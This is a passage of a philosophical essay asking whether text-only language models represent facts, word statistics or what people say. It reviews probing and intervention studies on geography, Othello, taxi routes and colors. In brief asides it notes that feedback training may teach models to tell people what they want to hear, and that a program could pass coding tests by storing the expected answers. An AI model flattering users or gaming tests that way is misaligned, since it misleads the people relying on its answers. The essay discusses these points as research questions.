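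To support the comparison, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. A network trained on millions of these recordings would learn to predict the next few seconds of experience. It would have far richer data than a language model, but it too would learn only from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that the two networks differ in degree, by how much information about the world their data contain.

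The comparison with light has limits. A sentence depends on both the facts and the writer, much as luminance depends on both reflectance and illumination. Context can help in both cases, since chapter headings suggest a novel and a visible shadow suggests dim light. But a card has to exist to reflect light into a camera, while a writer can describe a bridge that nobody built. People can even write a great deal about something, such as dragons, that never existed and so had no part in causing the text.

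Williams considers writing about absent things a significant hurdle for theories that base content on causes or information. How significant depends on the content. If only 5 of every 100 people who write "coconut" have a coconut in front of them, the word is poor evidence that a coconut is present. But nearly all 100 may write as if coconuts have hard shells, because that is true of coconuts everywhere. So the problem is mainly for the idea that a model's state represents a particular coconut on a particular occasion, since text can still contain clear evidence of general and lasting facts.

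False and fictional writing is a bigger problem. If most writers share a mistake, the text reflects their belief and may contain no evidence of the truth. A defender of the causal reply could say that a state represents whatever usually causes the relevant text, so occasional mistakes don't matter. That might work for capital cities, but it gives the wrong result for dragons. The usual causes of dragon stories are other dragon stories, so the state would represent stories, yet people can think about dragons themselves.

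Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to testimony. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said, and a language model may be connected to it in the same way. This is a good reason to accept that an indirect connection can be enough for representation. But as Grindrod notes, people also have direct connections to many things, while a language model's connections are all indirect. Someone who hears about uranium may already have seen metal and felt something heavy. Testimony may give people new contents only because they already have some contents of another kind.

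Even if the causal connection between facts and a model's states is good enough for representation, it doesn't determine whether those states represent the facts or the text. The facts reach the model only through the text, so its states can't carry more information about the facts than about the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that causal connections alone aren't sufficient for representation, because such connections don't explain how a state could be mistaken.

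### Borrowing reference from other speakers

People can refer to Aristotle without having met him, because earlier speakers passed his name on. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, each new speaker must also intend to refer to the same person as the speakers before them. It is controversial whether language models have intentions, so Grindrod turns to a theory by Gareth Evans.

Evans thought that a community associates a body of information with each name. Some speakers, whom he calls producers, can recognize the named thing and add to the information. Others, the consumers, rely on the producers' information to use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses, and so can use names meaningfully even though it depends on people to connect those names to the world. Evans also required speakers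 to intend to take part in the naming practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

Grindrod gets a similar result from Millikan's account of language. On her view, words survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers, and a particular use of a word is meaningful if that usefulness helps to explain why it occurred. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence, the usefulness of the words doesn't explain why the trail has that shape. It also explains little about the output of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before it. Grindrod thinks a large language model is different, because pretraining makes it sensitive to the reasons people use a word in one place and not another.

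On this reply, if a chatbot writes "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the sentence is about Poland, and it is false if the capital has moved. But Grindrod's claim is about outputs, and he doubts that pretraining gives a model the kind of content that mental states have. An office printer also produces sentences about Poland, though presumably nothing in its circuits represents Poland. So the linguistic reply could be right even if a model's inner states represent only tokens.

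Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, take a related approach to AI systems in general. As externalists, they hold that the content of a system's states or outputs depends partly on things outside the system. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that turns financial and social media data into a credit score between 1 and 1,000. Its programmers trained it to match the scores human assessors gave in millions of past cases. Lucie, an applicant, gets a score of 550 and wonders what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't find the answer in the list of weights. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that the answer lies in the system's causal history.

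However, SmartCredit's history doesn't settle whether its scores represent what a human assessor would say or the risk of lending to the applicant. If the assessors were too harsh on people who rent their homes, and SmartCredit gives a reliable renter a low score, that score is correct on the first reading but mistaken on the second. Similarly, even if a language model inherits content from people, that content could be the subject they were writing about or only the pattern of what they wrote.

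### Functions that involve the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training can supply what the causal connection lacks. Like use-based theorists of animal perception, they hold that a state can be mistaken because it has a function that it can fail to perform. They distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that prediction may serve, such as giving true answers. They argue that a model can acquire an ultimate function from human feedback, because raters are often told to prefer truthful answers. The model can have this function without being right most of the time. Prey animals, for example, may often react to predators that aren't there, since a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator.

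Grindrod finds it odd that training on feedback, a late and relatively minor stage, could determine whether a model has content. Most of the abilities that make people wonder whether language models mean anything come from pretraining. His objection isn't decisive. A dog may spend years learning to tell thousands of smells apart and then learn in a week to bark at explosives. That week determines what the bark is for, but it probably doesn't change what the dog's states for other smells represent. Similarly, feedback might give a function to a chatbot's answers without giving new content to all of the inner states that pretraining produced.

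Coelho Mollo and Millière more tentatively suggest two other sources of functions. One is a prompt that gives a few examples of a task, such as matching color names with their RGB codes. They think such examples can set a standard of success for the rest of the prompt, and cite research suggesting that a model processes the examples in a way that resembles a temporary round of training. This seems a weak basis for a function, because the weights don't change and a wrong answer has no consequences for the model.

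Their other suggestion is that a model that learns to predict lists of moves in the board game Othello may have to learn which moves are legal, and so acquire the function of predicting legal moves. This is more plausible, but games are an unusually favorable case because a complete list of moves determines where every piece is. No collection of sentences about Poland determines what its capital is.

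On this view, giving a model a camera or a body wouldn't necessarily help it represent things beyond text. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into simple steps. If the robot drops the apple, the failure doesn't change the language model's weights. They conclude that being inside a robot doesn't connect this model's states to apples, and that a chatbot trained with human feedback is a better candidate for having such a connection to the world.

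### Structures that do some work

Another way to connect a model's states to the world is structural correspondence, in which relations among the states match relations among things in the world. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighboring locations tend to have strong connections, so the network of cells resembles a map, and some researchers think rats use it to plan routes. Even in a language model trained only on text, similarities among the states for color words partly match similarities among the colors.

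As Newman's objection suggests, matching structures are too easy to find for a match to be enough by itself. Williams therefore holds that a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it, which involves two conditions:

- **Later processing must respond to the relation among the inner states.** Neurons might differ slightly in color, and their order from lightest to darkest might match the order of some things outside. But nothing in the brain responds to the colors of its neurons, so this match can't matter.
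- **The match must help to explain why the system succeeds.** Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids. Even if the frog's brain used those distances, the asteroids would have nothing to do with how it catches flies.

If a text-only model doesn't represent the world, the most likely alternative is that it represents text. "Turquoise" and "teal" may appear in similar sentences because the colors are similar. A model whose states match the statistics of color words will then also match the colors, but the match with the colors could be just a side effect. To decide which match explains the model's success, we need to know what counts as success.

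### When Poland moves its capital

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people notice. The model still answers "Warsaw", which is a failure if its task is to name the capital but a success if its task is to produce the most likely next token.

Williams compares only these two tasks. Two more situations help separate the middle candidate, what people say, from the other two. In one, the news spreads and people start to say "Kraków", but the model still isn't retrained. In the other, the capital never moves, but a hoax convinces most people that it has. The table shows whether the state behind the answer "Warsaw" is correct in each situation.

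| Situation | Content: likely next token in the training text | Content: what people now say | Content: the actual capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The capital moves, but few people know | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| The news spreads | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| The capital stays, but people believe a hoax | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |

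The model gives the same answer in every row, and nothing inside it changes, so its behavior can't show which column is right. Once the capital has moved, "Warsaw" is wrong when read as a sentence of English, and it would mislead a user who relied on it. But that error concerns what the user wanted, so it doesn't show that the state behind the answer was about Poland.

Williams proposes to answer the question by looking at how the model acquired its dispositions. He follows Shea, who thinks an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped produce or preserve the behavior in the past, as catching food did for the frog's snapping. For a language model, the equivalent history is its training.

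### What each kind of training rewards

A common error score for next-token training, measured in bits, is:

error = −log₂(probability of the actual next token)

Suppose 100 pages contain the words "the capital of Poland is", and 98 continue with "Warsaw" while 2 mistakenly continue with "Kraków". A model that gives Warsaw a probability of 0.98 and Kraków 0.02 has an average error of about 0.14 bits. If it were more confident in the correct answer, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, its average error would be about 0.20 bits. Training therefore favors the first set of probabilities, which matches the writers' mistakes as well as their knowledge. Williams likewise observes that pretraining doesn't detect the problem when the most likely continuation is false. Next-token prediction, as a standard of success, therefore favors content about tokens.

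With human feedback, success depends on how raters judge an answer. Williams argues that when they judge whether it is honest and helpful, its meaning helps determine how the model changes, so models trained this way can have the task of tracking the truth. But raters have to rely on their own beliefs about what is true. A rater who hasn't heard about the move will prefer "Warsaw", and one who checks an up-to-date source will prefer "Kraków". Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe this stage less generously, as training a model to tell people what they want to hear.

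A defender of the factual reading could reply that the raters' instructions asked for true answers, so a rater who approves "Warsaw" after the move has made a mistake. This helps if the instructions are part of what gives the model its function. But on Shea's approach, what matters is which outcomes actually shaped the model. Truth probably did shape it wherever raters checked the facts or already knew them. Where most raters shared a false belief, feedback would have favored the false answer, so content about what people believe would fit the training better.

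Developers can also reward a language model for writing programs that work. A computer runs each program on test cases and compares the results with the expected ones. A program that looks like good code but crashes gets no reward, so this training favors content about what code does when it runs over content about what code usually looks like. A program's behavior on a machine is something beyond text, so the model's task involves at least a small part of the world.

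A coding task need not involve everything the program is about. Suppose a model must write a program that returns the capital of any country, and one test expects "Warsaw" for Poland. If Poland moved its capital and the test stayed the same, the outdated program would pass and a corrected one would fail. A program could also pass by storing the answers to the tests and returning nothing useful for other countries. The reward depends on whether the results match tests that people wrote. Running code therefore gives the model good evidence about computation but no new connection to Poland.

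### Predicting text by way of the facts

A system can have the overall task of predicting text and still represent facts about the world in its intermediate steps. Williams describes a model that has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first represent a country's real capital and then adjust its answer to predict what this writer would most likely put next. Alternatively, it might rely on associations between the names of countries and cities, with no step that represents a fact about the world. Williams thinks we can't tell from the task alone which method a model uses.

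Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, but they argue that there is strong evidence that models represent it anyway. They compare training to natural selection and suggest that a set of weights has the function of doing whatever it did that reduced the error. If keeping track of capitals helped to predict text, then some weights could have the function of keeping track of capitals. A trait can have several functions when one serves another, as in Neander's example of the antelope gene.

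Pretraining measured the model's error against the text, even where the text was factually wrong. It is therefore unclear why a state in the model should represent the capital of a country rather than what people write about it. One answer is that a model has to predict people who disagree with each other. In the transcript of a quiz show, a contestant may say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the host may reply that it is Canberra. A model could predict both lines by keeping one state for the right answer and another for how much the speaker knows. This would require less storage than a separate list of capitals for every kind of speaker.

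A skeptic can describe the first state as representing what well-informed people say. This differs from the factual reading only when well-informed people are wrong, as they would be shortly after an unannounced move of the capital to Kraków, and pretraining never corrects a mistake that all of its sources share. What well-informed people say is therefore a stand-in for the fact, much as being the brightest region was a stand-in for being white. A defender of the factual reading can still argue that the fact is a better explanation. Well-informed writers agree about the capital because there is a government in Warsaw, and their agreement made a single state useful to the model. This argument seems reasonable for facts that many people have checked independently, but weaker for claims that everyone copied from one source.

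Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more basic doubt about whether such a state represents anything in the full sense. Wu separates states that merely encode statistical patterns from states that the system uses according to what they are about. A state of the second kind must also be able to be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organization, not just to an observer. Wu argues that theories based on function don't explain how a system first comes to have such states, because they rely at some point on ideas that apply only to systems that already represent things.

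Wu's last requirement, like Adams and Maher's demand that a system be able to correct itself, may be too strong, since an animal can apparently make a mistake without ever registering it. The argument about origins would also apply to animals. If theories of function can't explain how a language model came to represent Poland, they can't explain how the first animals came to represent food either, even though those animals had direct contact with what they ate.

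## Do experiments favor the world, token statistics or human descriptions?

A text-only model's states might represent facts, what people say about those facts, or only which tokens tend to occur together. To find out which, researchers need cases where the three differ. For example, Reno, Nevada, lies farther west than Los Angeles, but many people assume the opposite because Nevada is east of California.

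Suppose a model relies on an inner map of American cities when it writes about directions. The hypotheses predict different positions for Reno:

- If the map represents the world, Reno should be west of Los Angeles, as long as the training text contained some evidence of this, such as the two cities' coordinates.
- If it represents what people say, Reno should be to the east, assuming that most people who write about its position share the mistake.
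- If it represents token statistics, Reno's position should depend on which words its name occurs with. Reno might be close to Las Vegas simply because the same articles mention both.

The best-known experiments don't use cases like this. They test whether a model's states match the world and whether the model relies on that match. The second test matters because, as with the vision models, a probe can find information that the network never uses.

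### Reading places and dates from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, worked with two families of existing models, Llama-2 and Pythia. They fed each model the names of places, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a date such as the year a person died. They scored each probe on names it hadn't seen:

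R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The table gives the results for the largest Llama-2 model.

| Names | Number of names | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 |
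| Songs, books and movies | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 |

More flexible probes did little better. Larger models usually gave higher scores. Asking the model where a place was, instead of giving only its name, made almost no difference.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map might come from the probe. Suppose the model has one feature for being in France, another for being in Japan, and so on, but no information about where these countries are. A probe could learn to give every French place the coordinates of the middle of France. It would then produce a fairly good world map, even though the model had stored only which country each place is in.

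To test whether the spatial arrangement belongs to the model rather than the probe, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict the positions of places there. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe hadn't seen the country, while guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has a spatial arrangement. They also found single neurons that vary with place or date, including one in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activation has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. These neurons are better evidence that the arrangement belongs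 to the model, because no probe created them.

But even a map that belongs to the model could be a map of word statistics. People often mention neighboring cities together, and Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered the rough relative positions of a few hundred cities from how often their names occur together. They also cite a 2012 paper by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh. According to its title, *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Middle-earth doesn't exist, so a model's map of it would match only a description. A high R² for real cities is therefore compatible with all three hypotheses.

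### Moving cities on the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, use such a map. They first compared distances between countries with distances between the models' activations for them. The rank correlation averaged about 0.2, which means the two measures agreed on roughly 60 percent of comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe this result as not very robust and rely more on probes that could read a city's coordinates from its activation.

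In one experiment, a separate classifier was trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving a city's activation toward its true coordinates, as judged by the probe, made the classifier more accurate, while moving it away made the classifier less accurate and random changes had no effect. Moving Tokyo's activation toward Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered the score for Japan, though not by enough to change the answer. These results show that spatial information reaches the last layer in a form a classifier can use. Since the classifier isn't part of the language model, they don't show that the model uses this information to predict words.

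A second experiment, on GPT-Neo alone, tested word prediction directly. Chen and colleagues gave the model a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and changed the city's activation halfway through the network. Moving the activation toward the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

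Chen and colleagues suggest that the first change helped so little because the model was already doing about as well as it could. But a fall of 50 points to nearly zero means the model had been right only about half the time. If its answers depended heavily on the coordinates, one would expect better coordinates to correct more of its mistakes. A big enough change can also damage an activation in ways unrelated to geography, which could explain the large fall. Chen and colleagues compared their changes with random ones for the classifier but don't report that comparison for word prediction.

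The method may also have been too simple. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses Gurnee and Tegmark's data to look for curved arrangements of dates and places in Llama-2. If the activations for places lie on a curved surface, moving a city's activation along a probe's direction could take it off that surface, into a state the model never normally enters.

Chen and colleagues also trained probes to minimize distance over the Earth's surface rather than errors in latitude and longitude. For DeBERTa-v2, changes based on these probes raised the classifier's accuracy by a further 2.5 points, and they infer that the model represents something about the Earth's real geometry. That inference seems too quick, because if people tend to mention nearby places together, word statistics will also follow distance over the ground more closely than differences in longitude, since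 a given difference covers less ground near the poles.

### A vector that turns countries into capitals

There is better evidence that models use the relation between countries and capitals. Before modern language models, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) described a model that learned a vector, or list of numbers, for each word from the words around it. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the result to the vector for "Italy" gave a vector close to the one for "Rome". The researchers did this arithmetic themselves.

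Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that some language models do something similar on their own. They asked GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland and read off its top prediction at each layer. The prediction was "Poland" for several layers, then abruptly changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19 because of a vector that this layer added to the activation.

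Merullo and colleagues then added the same vector while the network processed a meaningless string, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. The string would normally lead the model to repeat "China", and nothing in it suggests capitals. With the added vector, the model's top guess became "Beijing". Across 248 countries and territories, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth to third among the model's guesses, and came first in 21.3 percent of cases. In about 37 percent, the vector had no real effect. They think this is because the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, especially countries that text rarely mentions. Sometimes the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

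This is good evidence that a relation among the model's states affects its answers, which is half of what Williams requires of an exploited correspondence. The failures don't favor any of the three hypotheses, because a model can't learn a fact, a common claim or a word pattern from text it has hardly seen.

The vector may still represent only a pattern in sentences about capitals. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives evidence against the narrowest version of this, in which the vector is tied to one form of question. The paper describes adding a country-to-capital vector to another model, GPT-J, while the model continued ordinary sentences. After "A couple of years ago I visited Mongolia, and I was", for example, the model wrote that the visitor was in Ulaanbaatar, although the prompt didn't contain the word "capital". The vector could represent a relation between countries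 and cities, or what people generally call the capital of each country.

### An Othello board that the model never saw

Games make it easier to compare a model's states with a world, because researchers know the complete state of the game at every move. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. A disc can change color many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

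In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to suggest legal moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

Goldstein and Levinstein also explain how a probe could mislead. It might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out the board itself. To check, Li and colleagues changed the activations to match a different board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. This would not have happened if the board had existed only in the probe's calculations.

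Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to find the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes are enough if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The earlier probes had classified squares as black, white or empty, which isn't how the model represents them. Nanda and colleagues could also control the model's moves by adding vectors to its activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

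Othello-GPT is the clearest case of a model that goes beyond counting which tokens follow which. But its training data contained no descriptions of the board, so the experiment can't test the hypothesis about human descriptions. Some of the games were also synthetic and didn't require discs on a physical board, so in those games the model tracked the state of an abstract game.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

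*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that models can seem to have learned a world model when they haven't. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would still make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

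A better test uses longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions can follow either one. A model that recognizes this succeeds at what Vafa and colleagues call compression. It succeeds at distinction if it recognizes that when two routes lead to different situations, some directions should be possible after one but not the other.

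Researchers trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence began with tokens for the starting point and the destination, followed by directions such as "north, east, southwest". The streets were real, but a program generated the routes. One model learned from shortest paths and another from random walks. The researchers then used a probe to try to read the taxi's current intersection from each model's last layer.

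| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, since neither model was perfect. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones, only 69 percent of its routes were valid, and when they replaced 10 percent, only 8 percent were. When they tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or crossed above other streets. They concluded that the models were far from having recovered the map of Manhattan.

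Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. They found a separate vector for nearly every intersection and tested whether the model used these vectors by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections from which the taxi could reach the destination in one turn, with a different turn required at each. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the second's. In 93 percent of 200 test scenes, the model then output the correct turn for the second intersection. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8 percent of scenes when they used the vectors of random intersections.

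The model may have produced an impossible map because its vectors for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, and the signal for the true position weakens on long trips, far from the destination. The vector for a wrong intersection can then dominate, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so this explanation seems to account for part of that failure, but perhaps not all.

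Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of the shortest-path model's intersections, compared with 99.6 percent of the random-walk model's. Vafa and colleagues' verdict therefore looks right for the shortest-path model but too harsh for the random-walk model, although both did poorly on compression. Training data made a similar difference in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on synthetic games did well on their measures and one trained on championship games did badly.

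The random-walk model's arrangement of intersections gives some support to the token hypothesis. For 91 percent of intersections, the vector was most similar to the average vector for intersections with the same legal turns. Intersections close together on the map also had similar vectors, though this tendency was weaker. A probe could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude almost perfectly (R² of 0.988), but Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that the model uses this layout. So, at least for this model, the probe's accuracy is little evidence of which relations guide the model's behavior.

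However, the turns that an intersection allows are also facts about its streets. Worlds like these have a fixed set of states and definite rules for moving between them. Under the Myhill-Nerode theorem, positions in such a world with exactly the same continuations count as one state, so any two different states allow different continuations if one looks far enough ahead. A vector that represents "the taxi is here" is therefore correct whenever one that represents "these are the sequences of turns that can follow" is correct, and vice versa. Experiments on taxis and board games can rule out simple token statistics, such as which turn usually follows another, but not complete statistics about which sequences can follow. The two contents would be correct on different occasions only if the city closed a street after training, much as they are when Poland moves its capital.

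### True statements and popular ones

Gurnee and Tegmark mention earlier work that found that language models linearly represent whether a statement is factual. The hypothesis about human descriptions is hardest to exclude in the case of truth. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 statements, each labeled true or false. If 970 of them are either true and widely believed or false and widely rejected, a state that perfectly tracked common belief would match 97 percent of the labels. A probe that found only this state could look like an excellent truth detector.

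The test depends on the other 30 statements, which should include popular falsehoods, such as that Reno is east of Los Angeles, and truths that few people believe. Even a probe that classified all of these correctly might be tracking what well-informed people write. The researcher would also need to change the state the probe found and check whether the model treated the statement differently in later answers.

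### Williams's test

Williams proposes a more direct comparison for structural correspondences, using relations on which facts and word statistics disagree. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia and Abuja the capital of Nigeria, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos". A researcher would adjust the activations at one layer to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the common word pairs more closely. The model probably exploits the match with the facts if the first change improves its performance more, and the match with the word statistics if the second does. Weakening the match it exploits should also harm performance more than weakening the other.

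Williams ties success to training, so he would score a model trained only on prediction by the probability it gives to likely continuations, and a model trained on human feedback by whether its answers are true. He could therefore reach different conclusions about the same inner structure, depending on which score he used.

Williams thinks Chen and colleagues' experiment on GPT-Neo only partly carries out this test. They adjusted the match with real geography but didn't try a rival structure based on word statistics. They also scored the model on whether it named the true country, although it had learned only to predict text. Beckmann and colleagues' work on taxis also covers only half of the test. They showed that a closer match with the taxi's true position improves performance, and compared some of their changes with random changes of the same size, but didn't strengthen a competing statistical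 structure. Williams mentions no experiment that has made the full comparison, and says that deciding between the hypotheses needs more empirical work.

The test would be hard to interpret even if someone ran it, partly because the result depends on the choice of texts. Suppose moving Australia's partner toward Canberra improves predictions by 0.2 bits in sentences about capitals but worsens them by 0.1 bits in sentences about vacations, where "Sydney" is more likely. If half of the sentences are about capitals, predictions improve by 0.05 bits on average. If only a fifth are, predictions worsen by 0.04 bits. The researcher could reverse the result by choosing different sentences. It would be better to report each kind of sentence separately and to select the layer in advance.

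The rival hypothesis, that the model relies on how often two names occur together, is also weaker than it could be. A model can learn from token statistics that "Canberra" usually follows "the capital of Australia is". A result in favor of Canberra would therefore count against simple co-occurrence, but not against the hypotheses that the model tracks more detailed statistics or what people say.

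Another worry about Williams's focus on success is that a representation needn't help a system succeed, as Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models*. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way around will get lost consistently, but the map still represents Toronto. Yetman doesn't take a position on whether models represent text or the world. But if he is right about success, a model that imitates a writer who is bad at geography could represent the real capitals and use them to produce wrong answers. Researchers should then test whether adjusting a state changes the answers as we would expect from its supposed content, as well as whether it improves them.

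The researcher could test human descriptions as well by adding a third adjustment. The three adjustments would move Reno on the model's map to its true position, to where most people think it is, and to where the words that usually appear near its name would put it. The model would then predict many kinds of text, including casual remarks about directions, tables of coordinates and accounts of trips. If it used one map for all of them and corrected for careless writers at a later step, the true position should improve its predictions overall, and most of all for the tables and trips. That result would be good evidence against the view that the map represents what most people say. To rule out what careful sources say as well, the researcher would need a fact that those sources got wrong but that other parts of the text revealed.

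## Can text-only training supply what sensory character needs?

Suppose a text-only model does represent the color red, and not just the word "red" or what people say about it. That still wouldn't give it an experience with the character of seeing red. Someone who reads in a novel that a door is crimson also represents a color, but they aren't seeing a crimson door. On theories like Dretske's and Tye's, a state with the character of seeing that door has to meet three requirements:

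- It is about a color.
- It represents the color in a sensory manner, as seeing does and reading doesn't.
- It picks out a specific shade, since crimson doesn't look like scarlet.

A state can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. The reader of the novel thinks about a color without representing it in a sensory manner. A designer who types the color code #DC143C picks out one exact shade, perhaps without ever having seen it. Someone who glimpses a car at dusk may see that it is reddish without seeing it as any particular shade of red.

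### Four ways of representing red

Bourget and Mendelovici compare four states that arguably all represent the same pure red. A person can see that red, think about it, or have a standing belief about it, which they keep when they aren't thinking about it. The early stages of their visual system can also represent it unconsciously. The table shows how Dretske and Tye distinguish seeing red from the other three.

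| State | Condition it fails | What it is like |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing red | None | Like seeing red |
| Thinking about red | Its content is conceptual | Disputed, but not like seeing red |
| Having a standing belief about red | Its content is conceptual | Nothing |
| Representing red unconsciously in early vision | It doesn't supply information to thought | Nothing |

If all four states have the same content, content alone can't explain why they differ in character. According to Bourget and Mendelovici, this is why most representationalists also appeal to the way a state represents its content. Anyone who relies on content alone would have to deny that the four states represent the same thing.

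A language model's weights store the information that ripe tomatoes are red even when nobody is using the model, and this stored information is a little like a standing belief. When the model processes a question about tomatoes, its activation might be more like a thought about red, or like the unconscious processing in early vision. So even conclusive evidence that the activation represents red wouldn't show that it represents red the way seeing red does.

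### What models learn about colors and sounds from text

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They put 18 common color words into hundreds of simple sentences about objects such as fans and skirts, and recorded the models' activations for each word. They then compared the similarities among these activations with distances in CIELAB, a color space in which distance corresponds to how different two colors look to people.

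With the same sentences for every color, BERT's best layer had a modest rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB. That means it matched CIELAB on about 62 percent of comparisons, such as whether violet is closer to purple or to olive, when chance would be 50 percent. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colors. Simple counts of which words occur near each other reached 0.17, so some of the pattern is available without a language model. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, presumably because those phrases carry little information about how anything looks.

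Williams warns that a match like this doesn't by itself show that a model represents colors. The match is also too coarse to pick out a specific shade. Abdou and colleagues found that it came mostly from broad groups, with violet close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and gray. Within a group, the models didn't consistently put the colors in the right order. On the theory that tracking determines the general quality and inner structure selects the shade, such a state might present something in the region of purple and pink, but no particular shade.

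*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether text-only models could connect color words with numerical color codes. A prompt might give GPT-3 the codes and names of some basic colors and many shades of red, then ask it to name the color whose code was that of navy blue. Because web pages contain tables of color codes, Patel and Pavlick also tested the models on rotated colors, where the word "red" went with another color's code but the distances between colors stayed the same. In a third version, they assigned the names at random.

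GPT-3 named 23 percent of the new colors correctly with the true codes, 21 percent with the rotated ones and 11 percent with the random ones. The scoring was generous, with "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The smaller GPT-2 models never got more than 11 percent right with the true codes. GPT-3 seems to have learned from text how colors relate to one another, and it could use a few examples to map those relations onto the color codes. But it did this almost as well with the rotated codes as with the true ones. So at least in this task, the relations weren't enough to determine which color is red, much as the differences around an evenly spaced color circle don't distinguish red from yellow.

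Models can also predict how similar people will find two colors or sounds. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of pairs of stimuli. Each prompt included three examples of human ratings and asked the model to rate another pair. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had learned only from text, but GPT-4 had also learned from images. The table gives the highest correlation with human judgments among the three models.

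| Kind of stimulus | Best correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Color | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

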